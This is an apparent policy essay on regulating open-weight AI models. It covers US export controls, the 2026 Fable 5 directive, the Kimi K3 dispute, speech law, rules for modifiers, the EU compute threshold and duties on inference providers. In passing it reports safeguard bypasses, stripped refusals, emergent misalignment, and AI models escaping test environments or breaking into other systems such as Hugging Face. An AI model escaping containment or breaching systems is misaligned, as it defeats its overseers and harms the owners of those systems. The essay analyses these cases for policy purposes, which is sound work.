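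| Ban on a foreign model | Does not bind the developer, who is abroad | Drives the model out of law-abiding companies at home |

### The American record, 2024 to 2026

The Biden administration considered restricting open weights and decided to wait. In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, reported that there was too little evidence on marginal risk to justify restrictions at that point or to rule them out for the future. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. The agency advised the government to build its capacity to monitor open models and to keep the option of restricting future ones. It also warned that a ban would prevent further evidence from being gathered.

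In January 2025, days before leaving office, the same administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created an export control for model weights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, companies needed a licence to export weights to any country if the model was closed and trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* adds that companies could not export these weights at all to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in a favoured group of countries could store them, and only in data centres with strict security.

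The rule exempted open-weight models. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks for the time being. The exemption also had a practical basis, because nobody can contain a file's worldwide distribution once it is published, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

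No company ever had to comply with the rule, because two days before the compliance date in May 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The department left the text in the federal regulations for another eighteen months. Congress's auditors at the GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the original rule in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation mostly about Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries.

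In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, suggested that the new administration opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). By the following summer the administration was more worried about what frontier models could do to computer networks. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked officials to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with the government. The order does not mention biological weapons,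 and it states that nothing in the part on the review authorises a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing a model.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different legal authority to require a licence for two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both were versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners who defend computer systems. After the release, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

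Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It objected that a narrow flaw in the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

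The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Access returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had in the meantime trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026), which amounts to a staged release.

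In early August officials showed the industry the voluntary review that the June order had called for. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the review exempted American open-weight models and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to extend it to open-weight models. At least for the moment, then, the review left out models that companies can't change or withdraw after release.

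### A service and a file

The June episode shows how much a government can do about a hosted model after release. Within three weeks, the government had the model switched off, let selected customers back in and obtained a better filter. None of this would have worked if Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on 9 June, because people around the world would have had copies by the time the letter arrived. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary with the weights could also study them to build a competing system.

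American export law fits this difference badly. The Bureau has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. But it has also held for years that no export occurs when a foreigner uses a program on an American server, as long as the user can't download the program and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A person chatting with Fable 5 was in that position. Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

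The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines how Commerce might defend the directive. The rules cover "deemed exports", in which someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. But a user of a hosted model never sees the weights or the code, and the Bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as release. Commerce could reply that access is equivalent to release because customers can train a rival model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay counters that the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

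The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, though the letter itself applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that if the Bureau can regulate remote access under existing law, it could claim authority over much of what cloud companies do for foreign customers. The November regulation moved slightly in that direction by requiring licences when data centres abroad supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. However, it deals with access to chips and doesn't settle whether a conversation with a model is an export.

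The export rules treat published files more leniently, excluding software that its owner has made widely available. The Harvard essay traces this provision on published material to First Amendment values and suggests that Anthropic might even have used it for Fable 5, though it suits a file that anyone can download much better than a model whose weights are secret. A developer that might need a licence to send its weights to one customer in Singapore may therefore need none to publish them to the entire world. The exclusion is defensible as a protection for publishing, but it is close to backwards as a way of controlling dangerous technology.

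### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Two independent indexes ranked it second and third among all models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), though Moonshot said K3 still trailed the most powerful proprietary models. Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation from American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign companies, would be "on the table". A month earlier, the administration had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to that list to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

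These threats would have done little about K3 itself. The Entity List restricts what others may supply to a listed company, so listing Moonshot might make it harder for the company to buy chips for its next model, but would not remove K3 from American computers.

On 24 July a large group of technology companies published the open letter on Microsoft's site. In response to the safety argument for closed models, they wrote that "relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe". They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing. OpenAI signed the letter, although Axios had reported two days earlier that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models.

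Anthropic did not sign. In the statement Anthropic published a few days later, Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese models for a practical reason: "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban would protect American AI companies from competition and leave criminals with their copies. He said his greatest fear was an authoritarian government with the most powerful models, a danger that did not depend on whether anyone published the weights. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and the mandatory tests for open and closed models that he had already proposed. He said the tests would need to be global, and he thought China might cooperate to some extent because it also has reasons to fear biological weapons.

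He disagreed with the signatories' view that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and expects the reverse in biology. A capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence takes years to organise even in the best case. The letter discusses cybersecurity at some length but never mentions biology.

Some critics doubted that safety was the real issue. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote that Anthropic's argument about China concerns which state holds the capability, which may be sound American policy without being an argument about safety. The Next Web saw an inconsistency, because Anthropic had argued in June that it was pointless to restrict Fable 5 for something other models could also do, and the signatories made the same case for open weights in July. But Anthropic's June argument covered only abilities that were already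 widespread, so it doesn't imply that a new ability is harmless to publish.

Amodei faces a harder problem when an open model fails the test. A developer can repair a hosted model with a better filter, as Anthropic did in June, but has no equivalent repair for a file that anyone can alter. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights as a category, but a binding test would therefore stop the publication of any model above a certain level of dangerous ability until someone invents safeguards that last. Scott Alexander noticed this problem in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, where he called Anthropic's support for open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" ambiguous, given that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

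Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, accepts that consequence. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) agrees that a general ban on open models is a terrible idea but thinks they should face the same review as closed ones, and that the government should ban any model that fails. His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test because of an outside testing company's setup error and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in a review that would cover version 1.1 but exempt version 1.2 because of a business decision about the weights. He also cites security researchers who say that K3 escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

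MacCarthy responds to the objection that anyone can strip an open model of its safeguards. He says that people can also do this to closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation, and that the possibility is "simply not a good reason for failing to put them in place". He dismisses the objection too quickly, because the company that hosts a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer.

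He is more persuasive on enforcement. Most people get open models from a repository such as Hugging Face, or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. This matters more for large models. According to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than the 1.1 terabytes of memory on a server with eight 141-gigabyte chips. Few criminals own equipment that can run it, so a ban that bound the cloud companies would take K3 away from most of them. It would not stop the ring with 2,000 fake accounts, because a model that runs on an ordinary graphics card can produce the ring's small talk.

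Alexander would not restrict open weights for now, though he expects that the world will eventually have to. He argues that governments rarely make sacrifices to prevent a disaster and usually overreact after the first one, so safety advocates should use their influence only on dangers that give no warning. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is one of these, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He expects criminal misuse to give warning, because AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and an attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to cause a panic and a ban. Hacking would probably lead to a ban sooner. He advises people who share his worries to say "here is our honest prediction, but we take no action".

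### How much a release adds, and how long a control lasts

Alexander and the signatories both rely on claims about timing, and there is some evidence for these claims. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, depending on the measure. Uren, who reports the estimate, notes that the open models in the comparison dated from April and that K3 looked like a significant advance on them. Alexander puts the general lag at about six months and says it has held for several years.

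As an example of what frontier models could do that month, Uren describes the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. They were running without safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full ability. If the lag holds, anyone could download a model about as capable sometime between November 2026 and February 2027, and somebody would then remove its safeguards too.

Even a few months' gap is useful if governments and companies act during it. Governments can test today's hosted models to learn what next year's free ones will do, and software companies can fix the flaws that those models find. A release control could lengthen the gap only if it bound the developer about to publish the strongest weights, which in 2026 was usually a Chinese company. Requiring an American licence for a model weaker than K3 would delay its developer without protecting anyone. If Meta or OpenAI wanted to publish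 weights as capable as the best hosted models, refusing a licence might delay the wide availability of that capability by half a year.

This could change quickly, because it depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish open weights. According to CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Beijing announced draft export controls in October that may signal a turn away from them. If the controls took effect, American companies could become the main source of strong open models, and American release rules would matter much more.

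The NTIA's notion of marginal risk is the right measure for a single release, but the result depends on which models the release is compared with. Suppose that a criminal group has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into a hospital's network with the models it can already download, and a 34 per cent chance with a new one. The release adds four points, and a regulator who blamed it for all 34 would block nearly everything. Now suppose that ten releases in a row add four points each. Each increase is small, but together they raise the group's chance to 70 per cent. The regulator could instead compare every model with what was available on a fixed date. That would show the cumulative increase, but it would also mean blocking some models when people could already download others with the same abilities.

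The dispute over Fable 5 was in effect about marginal risk. Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and that every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The Commerce Department had no power to switch off Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic's report is right, the directive protected nobody from the technique that prompted it. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, but government researchers could easily repeat the comparison, and a regulator required to do so before acting might never have sent the letter.

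Publishing weights is risky because a government that wrongly delays a release can allow it a month later, but it cannot undo a release it wrongly allowed. This is also the weak point in Alexander's plan. A ban after the first serious attack would stop the next model, but the one the attackers used would stay in circulation, and people would keep improving it with fine-tuning and better tools. The plan works only if that model cannot already do something much worse. Alexander himself admits that bioterrorism attempts are so rare, and AI is advancing so fast, that a large attack may become possible before a small one has served as a warning.

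Delay also has drawbacks, and Hugging Face encountered one in July. When its staff tried to analyse the break-in with hosted frontier models, the safeguards blocked them because the work meant submitting real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own hardware. It processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company. This is the best evidence for the signatories' claim that defenders need open models. A vetted programme like the one for Mythos 5 could meet the same need, but only for organisations that had joined before they were attacked.

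Overall, the evidence favours a short mandatory test for the few models that would surpass every model whose weights are already published, but not a general licence, which would mostly apply to models that add nothing new.

### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers cannot yet publish weights that stay safe in anyone's hands. If they could, much of this dispute would disappear. MacCarthy says that removing the safeguards sometimes takes only minutes, and cites a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic. The model answered rather than refusing, though this does not prove that the method it gave would work.

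Ordinary safety training teaches a model to decline requests it could fulfil, so the dangerous knowledge remains in the weights. Researchers who want more durable safeguards try to keep it out. One way is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Another is modular training, which generally confines some kinds of knowledge to a separate part of the model, so the developer can leave that part out of the published version. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentions recent work on modular training by the company and AE Studio, and calls such methods promising.

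These methods make misuse harder because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, not just switch off a refusal. A graduate student without specialist data might fail at this where a state laboratory would succeed. The methods also work better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out much of virology and still have a good programming assistant, but can hardly leave out the ability to find software flaws, because programmers need it to fix them. Durable safeguards therefore help least against cyberattacks, the danger that open models are closest to enabling.

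With such research, release tests could also measure how much effort and expertise it takes to restore a dangerous skill, not just a model's raw ability. A developer could then publish a very capable model if restoring such skills was hard enough.

### Speech and informational materials

An American law that required permission to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

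It is less clear that model weights count as speech than that source code does. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, whereas people cannot read a model's weights, which may be a trillion numbers. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a government that restricts publication because of what a model might tell people comes close to regulating content. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless.

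A licensing office for model weights could work under rules like those the Supreme Court set for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The Court required a censor to decide promptly, to go to court itself if it wanted to suppress a film, and to bear the burden of proof there. The licensing office could have a deadline of perhaps 30 days, with a judge available soon after. These rules would also address much of Anthropic's complaint about the June directive, which arrived without warning or details of the government's concern.

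Sanctions law contains another limit. The Treasury's sanctions rest mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. An exception in that law, the Berman Amendment, stops the president from using it against "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that Legion Legaltech, which sued over the Fable directive, argues that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials too. The argument faces an extra obstacle in the Fable case because export controls rest on a different statute, which lacks the exception.

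The exception could matter more for a ban on Chinese models. It doesn't apply to the Entity List, but that list doesn't stop Americans from downloading anything. Treasury sanctions could, and so could a 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries. The Harvard essay argues that this order is a poor basis for the Fable directive because its drafters had imports in mind, but that objection wouldn't apply to K3, which is an import. However, the order also relies on the 1977 statute, so a company that wanted to keep using K3 could argue in court that a file of numbers anyone can download for free is informational material.

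## Rules for those who modify someone else's model

Testing a model before release covers only the version its developer publishes. Within days, other people may publish altered versions that nobody has tested, and a law that binds only the original developer does not apply to them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses what to do about these people, whom it calls downstream developers. The term covers anyone who fine-tunes another company's model or changes it in some other way, such as by connecting it to software that lets it use tools.

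### What a modifier can change

People who modify a model can weaken its safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets eroded models' safety training. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could therefore weaken the model's refusals without knowing it. Other researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service until it acted on harmful instructions, so a developer can miss a dangerous change even to a model it hosts.

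A modifier can also add abilities. Williams and colleagues describe a study by Davidson and others, which measured each technique for improving a model by the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and many to more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. LeanCo, the invented software company, used 6 × 10^24 operations to train its best model. If a customer applied a technique equivalent to a fivefold increase, the model would perform the relevant tasks like one trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. LeanCo would then have safety-tested a much weaker model than the one in use.

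If LeanCo had published the weights, it would probably never hear about the change, and it might not hear about an accident either. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that unless a model counts as a systemic risk, the EU's Act does not require its developer and the companies that build on it to tell each other about serious incidents.

Nobody knows how much harm modified models have done. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases. They suggest that it is hard to prove a modification caused a particular harm, and that reporters rarely look into which model someone used. Their most plausible example is deepfakes, because people have modified image generators such as Stable Diffusion to make more realistic ones. So far, the case for regulating modifiers rests more on laboratory results than on known cases of harm.

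### Whom to hold responsible

Governments could regulate modifiers directly, require original developers to reduce the risk of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law. Williams and colleagues see serious problems with each option and think governments will need to combine them.

A regulator with power over modifiers could act against whoever made a dangerous change, without waiting for the original developer. Even a simple duty to register would show the government who modifiers are and what they do. But there are a great many modifiers. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues were writing, and many seemed to be altered versions of other models. A rule that a large company could easily handle might drive out a start-up, and a hobbyist might ignore it, assuming nobody would check. Modifiers also often know too little about the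 original model to judge what they have done to it.

Original developers are fewer and richer than modifiers, and some already take precautions. They can restrict fine-tuning, check who their customers are, watch for dangerous changes, and leave a safety margin in their tests to allow for modifications that make the model more capable. But a developer that has to answer for its customers' changes may forbid most of them or keep its customers under close surveillance. It could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company from doing. The regulator would still have no power over a modifier who got around the controls, and many of these precautions are impractical for open models.

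Guidance and negligence law would avoid most of these burdens, and courts could deal with dangers that legislators had not foreseen. But many modifiers would ignore the guidance, and victims would struggle to prove that a modifier had been careless and that the carelessness had harmed them.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance. Governments that regulate original developers should also require them to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should meanwhile track harm from modified models, and regulate modifiers only if the other measures prove insufficient.

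They sketch a narrow rule for that case. It would apply only to changes to a model the law already regulates, and only if the modifier knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had some other reason to think the change might create an unacceptable risk. The modifier would have to register, describe the change and its purpose, and show that the risk was still acceptable or that new precautions had dealt with it.

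This is a sensible order for hosted models. With open-weight models, duties on modifiers matter more but are harder to enforce. In the invented fraud case, the pseudonymous person who stripped out the model's refusals did what the proposed rule describes. If the original model was regulated, that person would have to register but certainly wouldn't. The duty could still be useful if repositories and inference providers had to refuse altered versions from unregistered modifiers, but Williams and colleagues leave the question of how to regulate those companies to later research.

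### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act does not specify when a modifier takes on the duties of an original developer, or "provider", so the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines to address this. They consider a modifier to be the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They treat it as a sign of such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

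Suppose a developer trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training took 3 × 10^25 operations. The threshold for a modifier is therefore a third of that, 10^25 operations, which is also the amount the EU treats as a sign of systemic risk in a model trained from scratch. A company that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand books, uses 2.4 × 10^20 operations, about one forty-thousandth of the threshold. On a single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the fine-tuning would take a week, and reaching the threshold would take almost 800 years.

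Even a modifier who repeated all of a frontier developer's training after the initial phase would probably stay below the threshold, since mid-2025 estimates put those later phases at only 10 to 20 per cent of total training computation. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, but describes it as primarily forward-looking because the Commission expects modifiers to use more computation over time.

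| Original model | Operations used to train it | Line for a modifier |
|---|---|---|
| LeanCo's best model | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| The 400-billion-parameter model | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| BigCo's largest model | 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| A systemic-risk model whose total the modifier can't know or estimate | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same data takes more operations in a large model than in a small one, so a fixed number would have treated similar changes differently. But a fraction lets modifiers use the most computation before any duty applies on the models that took the most to train, which tend to be the most capable. The rule also produces an odd result when the original developer keeps its total secret. A modifier of BigCo's model who can't estimate the total faces a threshold 50 times lower than one who knows it.

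A modifier who crosses the threshold must document the change, publish a summary of the new training data and have a copyright policy for it. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission's reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the threshold applies only to outsiders. Changes that the original developer makes, or has someone else make on its behalf, count as further work on the same model. This makes it harder to escape the rules through a subsidiary.

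The test misses nearly all the changes that worry safety researchers, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computation. It also lets companies split up the training. Hacker and Holweg write in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the Commission's consultation draft would also have covered a modifier whose work first took the combined total past 10^25 operations. The final section on modifiers has no such clause. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the second company has used only 22 per cent of the original amount, which is below the test's threshold.

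The Commission has left itself some room to act, because the fraction is only an indication of whether a model has changed significantly. It could argue that a week of fine-tuning had transformed a model's systemic risk. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the fraction as if it were the whole test, and says that most fine-tuning will not make developers providers. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Until it does, a company that has stayed far below a third will reasonably assume that it has no duties as a provider.

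### Judging a change by its consequences

Hacker and Holweg, writing about the consultation draft, would keep the one-third threshold and add a second test. They object to counting operations alone because a little fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. They also give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the duties applied only to original developers, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot, because the original developer did not make the change and an ordinary chatbot falls outside the Act's rules for high-risk uses.

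Under the proposal, every modifier would carry out a "consequence scan", a short structured review of what might go wrong. The method comes from engineering, where companies rank possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A modifier would become a provider if the scan revealed a major new risk, however little computation the change took. The heaviest duties would apply only if the modification changed the model's systemic risk.

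The scan would also cover changes that involve no training, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Hacker and Holweg would not normally regulate a company that connects a model to its ordinary archive, but they would expect a scan to reveal major risks if the documents came from a nuclear oversight agency.

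Under these rules, the original developer would test the unmodified model on general benchmarks, and the modifier would test the altered one in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the original, investigators can later run the same request through both versions to see which company introduced a fault.

This is a much better test of danger than a count of operations, but a modifier would find its result harder to predict. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a company connects a model to outdated maintenance manuals, and workers may die as a result. They would not treat this company as a model provider, because the fault lies in the choice of documents and negligence law already covers it. In another example, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports and the model then falsely accuses someone of a crime, and they would treat that company as a provider. The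 distinction follows a principle, but a small business without a specialist lawyer could hardly be expected to guess it.

The rule that Williams and colleagues sketch has a simpler trigger for the most worrying cases, in which people deliberately remove a model's refusals. These people know what they have done and often advertise it when they upload the result. To detect accidental damage, a modifier could rerun the original developer's safety tests after fine-tuning and compare the scores. Williams and colleagues already recommend that original developers supply or suggest such tests. Rerunning them would be a modest burden for a company with a product to sell, but it would not stop people who want an unsafe model.

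### California's open-source amendments

A legislator can also make the original developer police its modifiers. California tried this, and changed its mind in 2026.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that technology bills too often assume that one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens downstream. Slater's main example is a 2025 California law on children's safety, not AI models. It required operating system providers to ask users their age when they set up an account and to pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux, the open-source operating system, may have no user accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had merely contributed code.

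After open-source developers objected, California legislators amended a follow-up bill, *AB 1856*, to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater adds that Colorado took a similar approach. Slater does not want a general exemption for open software and, like Buytaert, would match each party's duties to what it controls.

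California's AI Transparency Act raised the same problem for AI models. The Act requires companies that offer image, video or audio generators to embed in the output a hidden label showing which system made it. Under the original text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a company that licensed its generator to others had to require them by contract to keep the generator able to embed the label. If the company learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

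GitHub, which hosts software projects, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in opposing the revocation rule. They argued that open-source licences are permanent and irrevocable so that people can safely build on one another's work. They also argued that the Act already applied directly to anyone who modified and deployed a generator, and proposed that developers should only have to notify the people downstream.

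Other open-source advocates disagreed. In a template letter, the Software Freedom Conservancy accused the companies of "purposely misunderstanding" open-source licensing, and pointed out that the GPL, a widely used licence, already has clauses for conflicts with other legal obligations. Under those clauses, anyone who can't obey both the law and the licence must stop distributing the software. The clauses don't give the original author a general power to cancel someone else's permission, so they only partly answer GitHub's objection.

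The legislature largely accepted the companies' argument. The amended law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026. Under the text published by CalMatters (2026), if a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the generator so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to either end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee who receives a notice must repair the generator or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours. If the licensee refuses or does not reply, the developer must tell the state's attorney general, who can sue for $5,000 per violation.

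The new version gives enforcement to the attorney general, who can take a company to court once a developer has named it. The developer itself can't retrieve a downloaded file. This approach is weak because it works only if the developer knows about the change and can identify who made it. The law expressly does not require developers to monitor or investigate licensees, so a developer that never looks will have nothing to report. The law also doesn't require hidden labels on text. If the fraud ring used a modified generator to make profile photographs for its 2,000 accounts, the photographs would need hidden labels, but the messages that deceived the victims would not.

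## Duties and liability for companies that run models for customers

California's amended law can't make a developer retrieve model weights that somebody has downloaded. An inference provider has more control because its customers send text to its machines, and it can stop answering them. One alternative to restricting weights is therefore to regulate access by requiring companies that run models for others to know their customers and cut off those who misuse the models.

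### What a provider can see and do

Suppose the fraud ring with 2,000 fake accounts buys access directly from an inference provider instead of using the marketing tool. At signup, the provider gets an email address, perhaps a phone number, and the internet address of the connection. It can also ask for an identity document or a company registration. From the payment, it learns the card or bank account used and can see whether several customers share one. After that, every prompt and answer passes through the provider's machines. Some providers delete this text quickly or promise not to look at it, but they still measure volume for billing. With a few weeks of records, a provider can compare customers and notice forty accounts that send nearly the same instructions at the same hours.

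| What the provider observes | What it can do | Why the ring might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details | Verify identity, refuse service | It buys accounts from people who passed the check |
| Payment | Reject some cards, link accounts that share one | It uses a different card for each account |
| Prompts and answers | Filter requests, suspend the customer | Most of its messages are small talk |
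| Volume and timing | Cap use, ask about a sudden jump | It spreads the work over many accounts |
| Patterns across accounts | Suspend the whole group | It spreads the accounts over several providers |

The provider can also keep records and report what it finds to the police or to other providers. Records are useful even if the provider notices nothing at the time, because investigators who later identify one of the ring's accounts can use the records to find the rest.

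How much of this a company can do depends on what it sells. A developer that hosts its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, can do everything in the table and also retrain the model. A cloud provider that serves other firms' models knows its customers equally well, but usually can't do more to a model than put a filter around it. If the model is closed, its developer may understand the weaknesses while the cloud provider has the customers' names, so neither can investigate alone.

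A cloud company that only rents out hardware knows who pays, how many chips they use and how much data goes in and out. The customer installs the model and handles the prompts, which the company may be unable to read without breaking into the customer's machine. Requiring such a company to filter prompts would be pointless, but it could check identities and respond to complaints.

### When a wrongdoer needs a provider

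These duties achieve little against people who can run the model themselves, which mostly requires enough memory to hold the model's weights. The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Companies often compress weights to four bits per parameter, with some loss of quality.

| Model size | Weights at four bits | Hardware to hold them |
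|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | A laptop |
| 34 billion | 17 GB | One good gaming graphics card |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | At least seven 80 GB data-centre chips |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1.4 TB | At least eighteen such chips |

The real requirement is somewhat higher, because the chips must also hold the conversations in progress.

The fraud ring belongs in the top row. If each of its 2,000 accounts sends 50 messages a day of about 40 tokens each, the ring needs 4 million tokens a day. A gaming graphics card running an eight-billion-parameter model might write 500 tokens a second when it handles many conversations at once. At that rate, it would write the day's messages in a little over two hours and need a few more hours to read the victims' replies. The ring might still buy access for convenience, and a provider could catch it. But if a strict provider cut it off, the ring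 would only need to buy a graphics card to continue.

A gang that wants to use Kimi K3 to hack hospitals needs a lot of computing power. It could rent twenty data-centre chips for $1,200 a day, assuming each chip costs $2.50 an hour. Many gangs could afford that, but the company renting out the chips could at least find out who was paying.

### Stout's case for policing access

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that governments should police access to models and not regulate the weights. The essay appeared a week after Moonshot launched K3 and two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The White House had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model's abilities through a platform built to evade detection, and of using export-controlled chips accessed through Thailand. Stout points out that neither accusation involves open weights, since Moonshot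 could have done the same things and kept K3 secret.

Stout shares the usual objections to a ban on open weights, and adds that the weights earn no revenue that a government could cut off. The legal tools the administration might use to carry out its threats also work better on services and transactions than on files.

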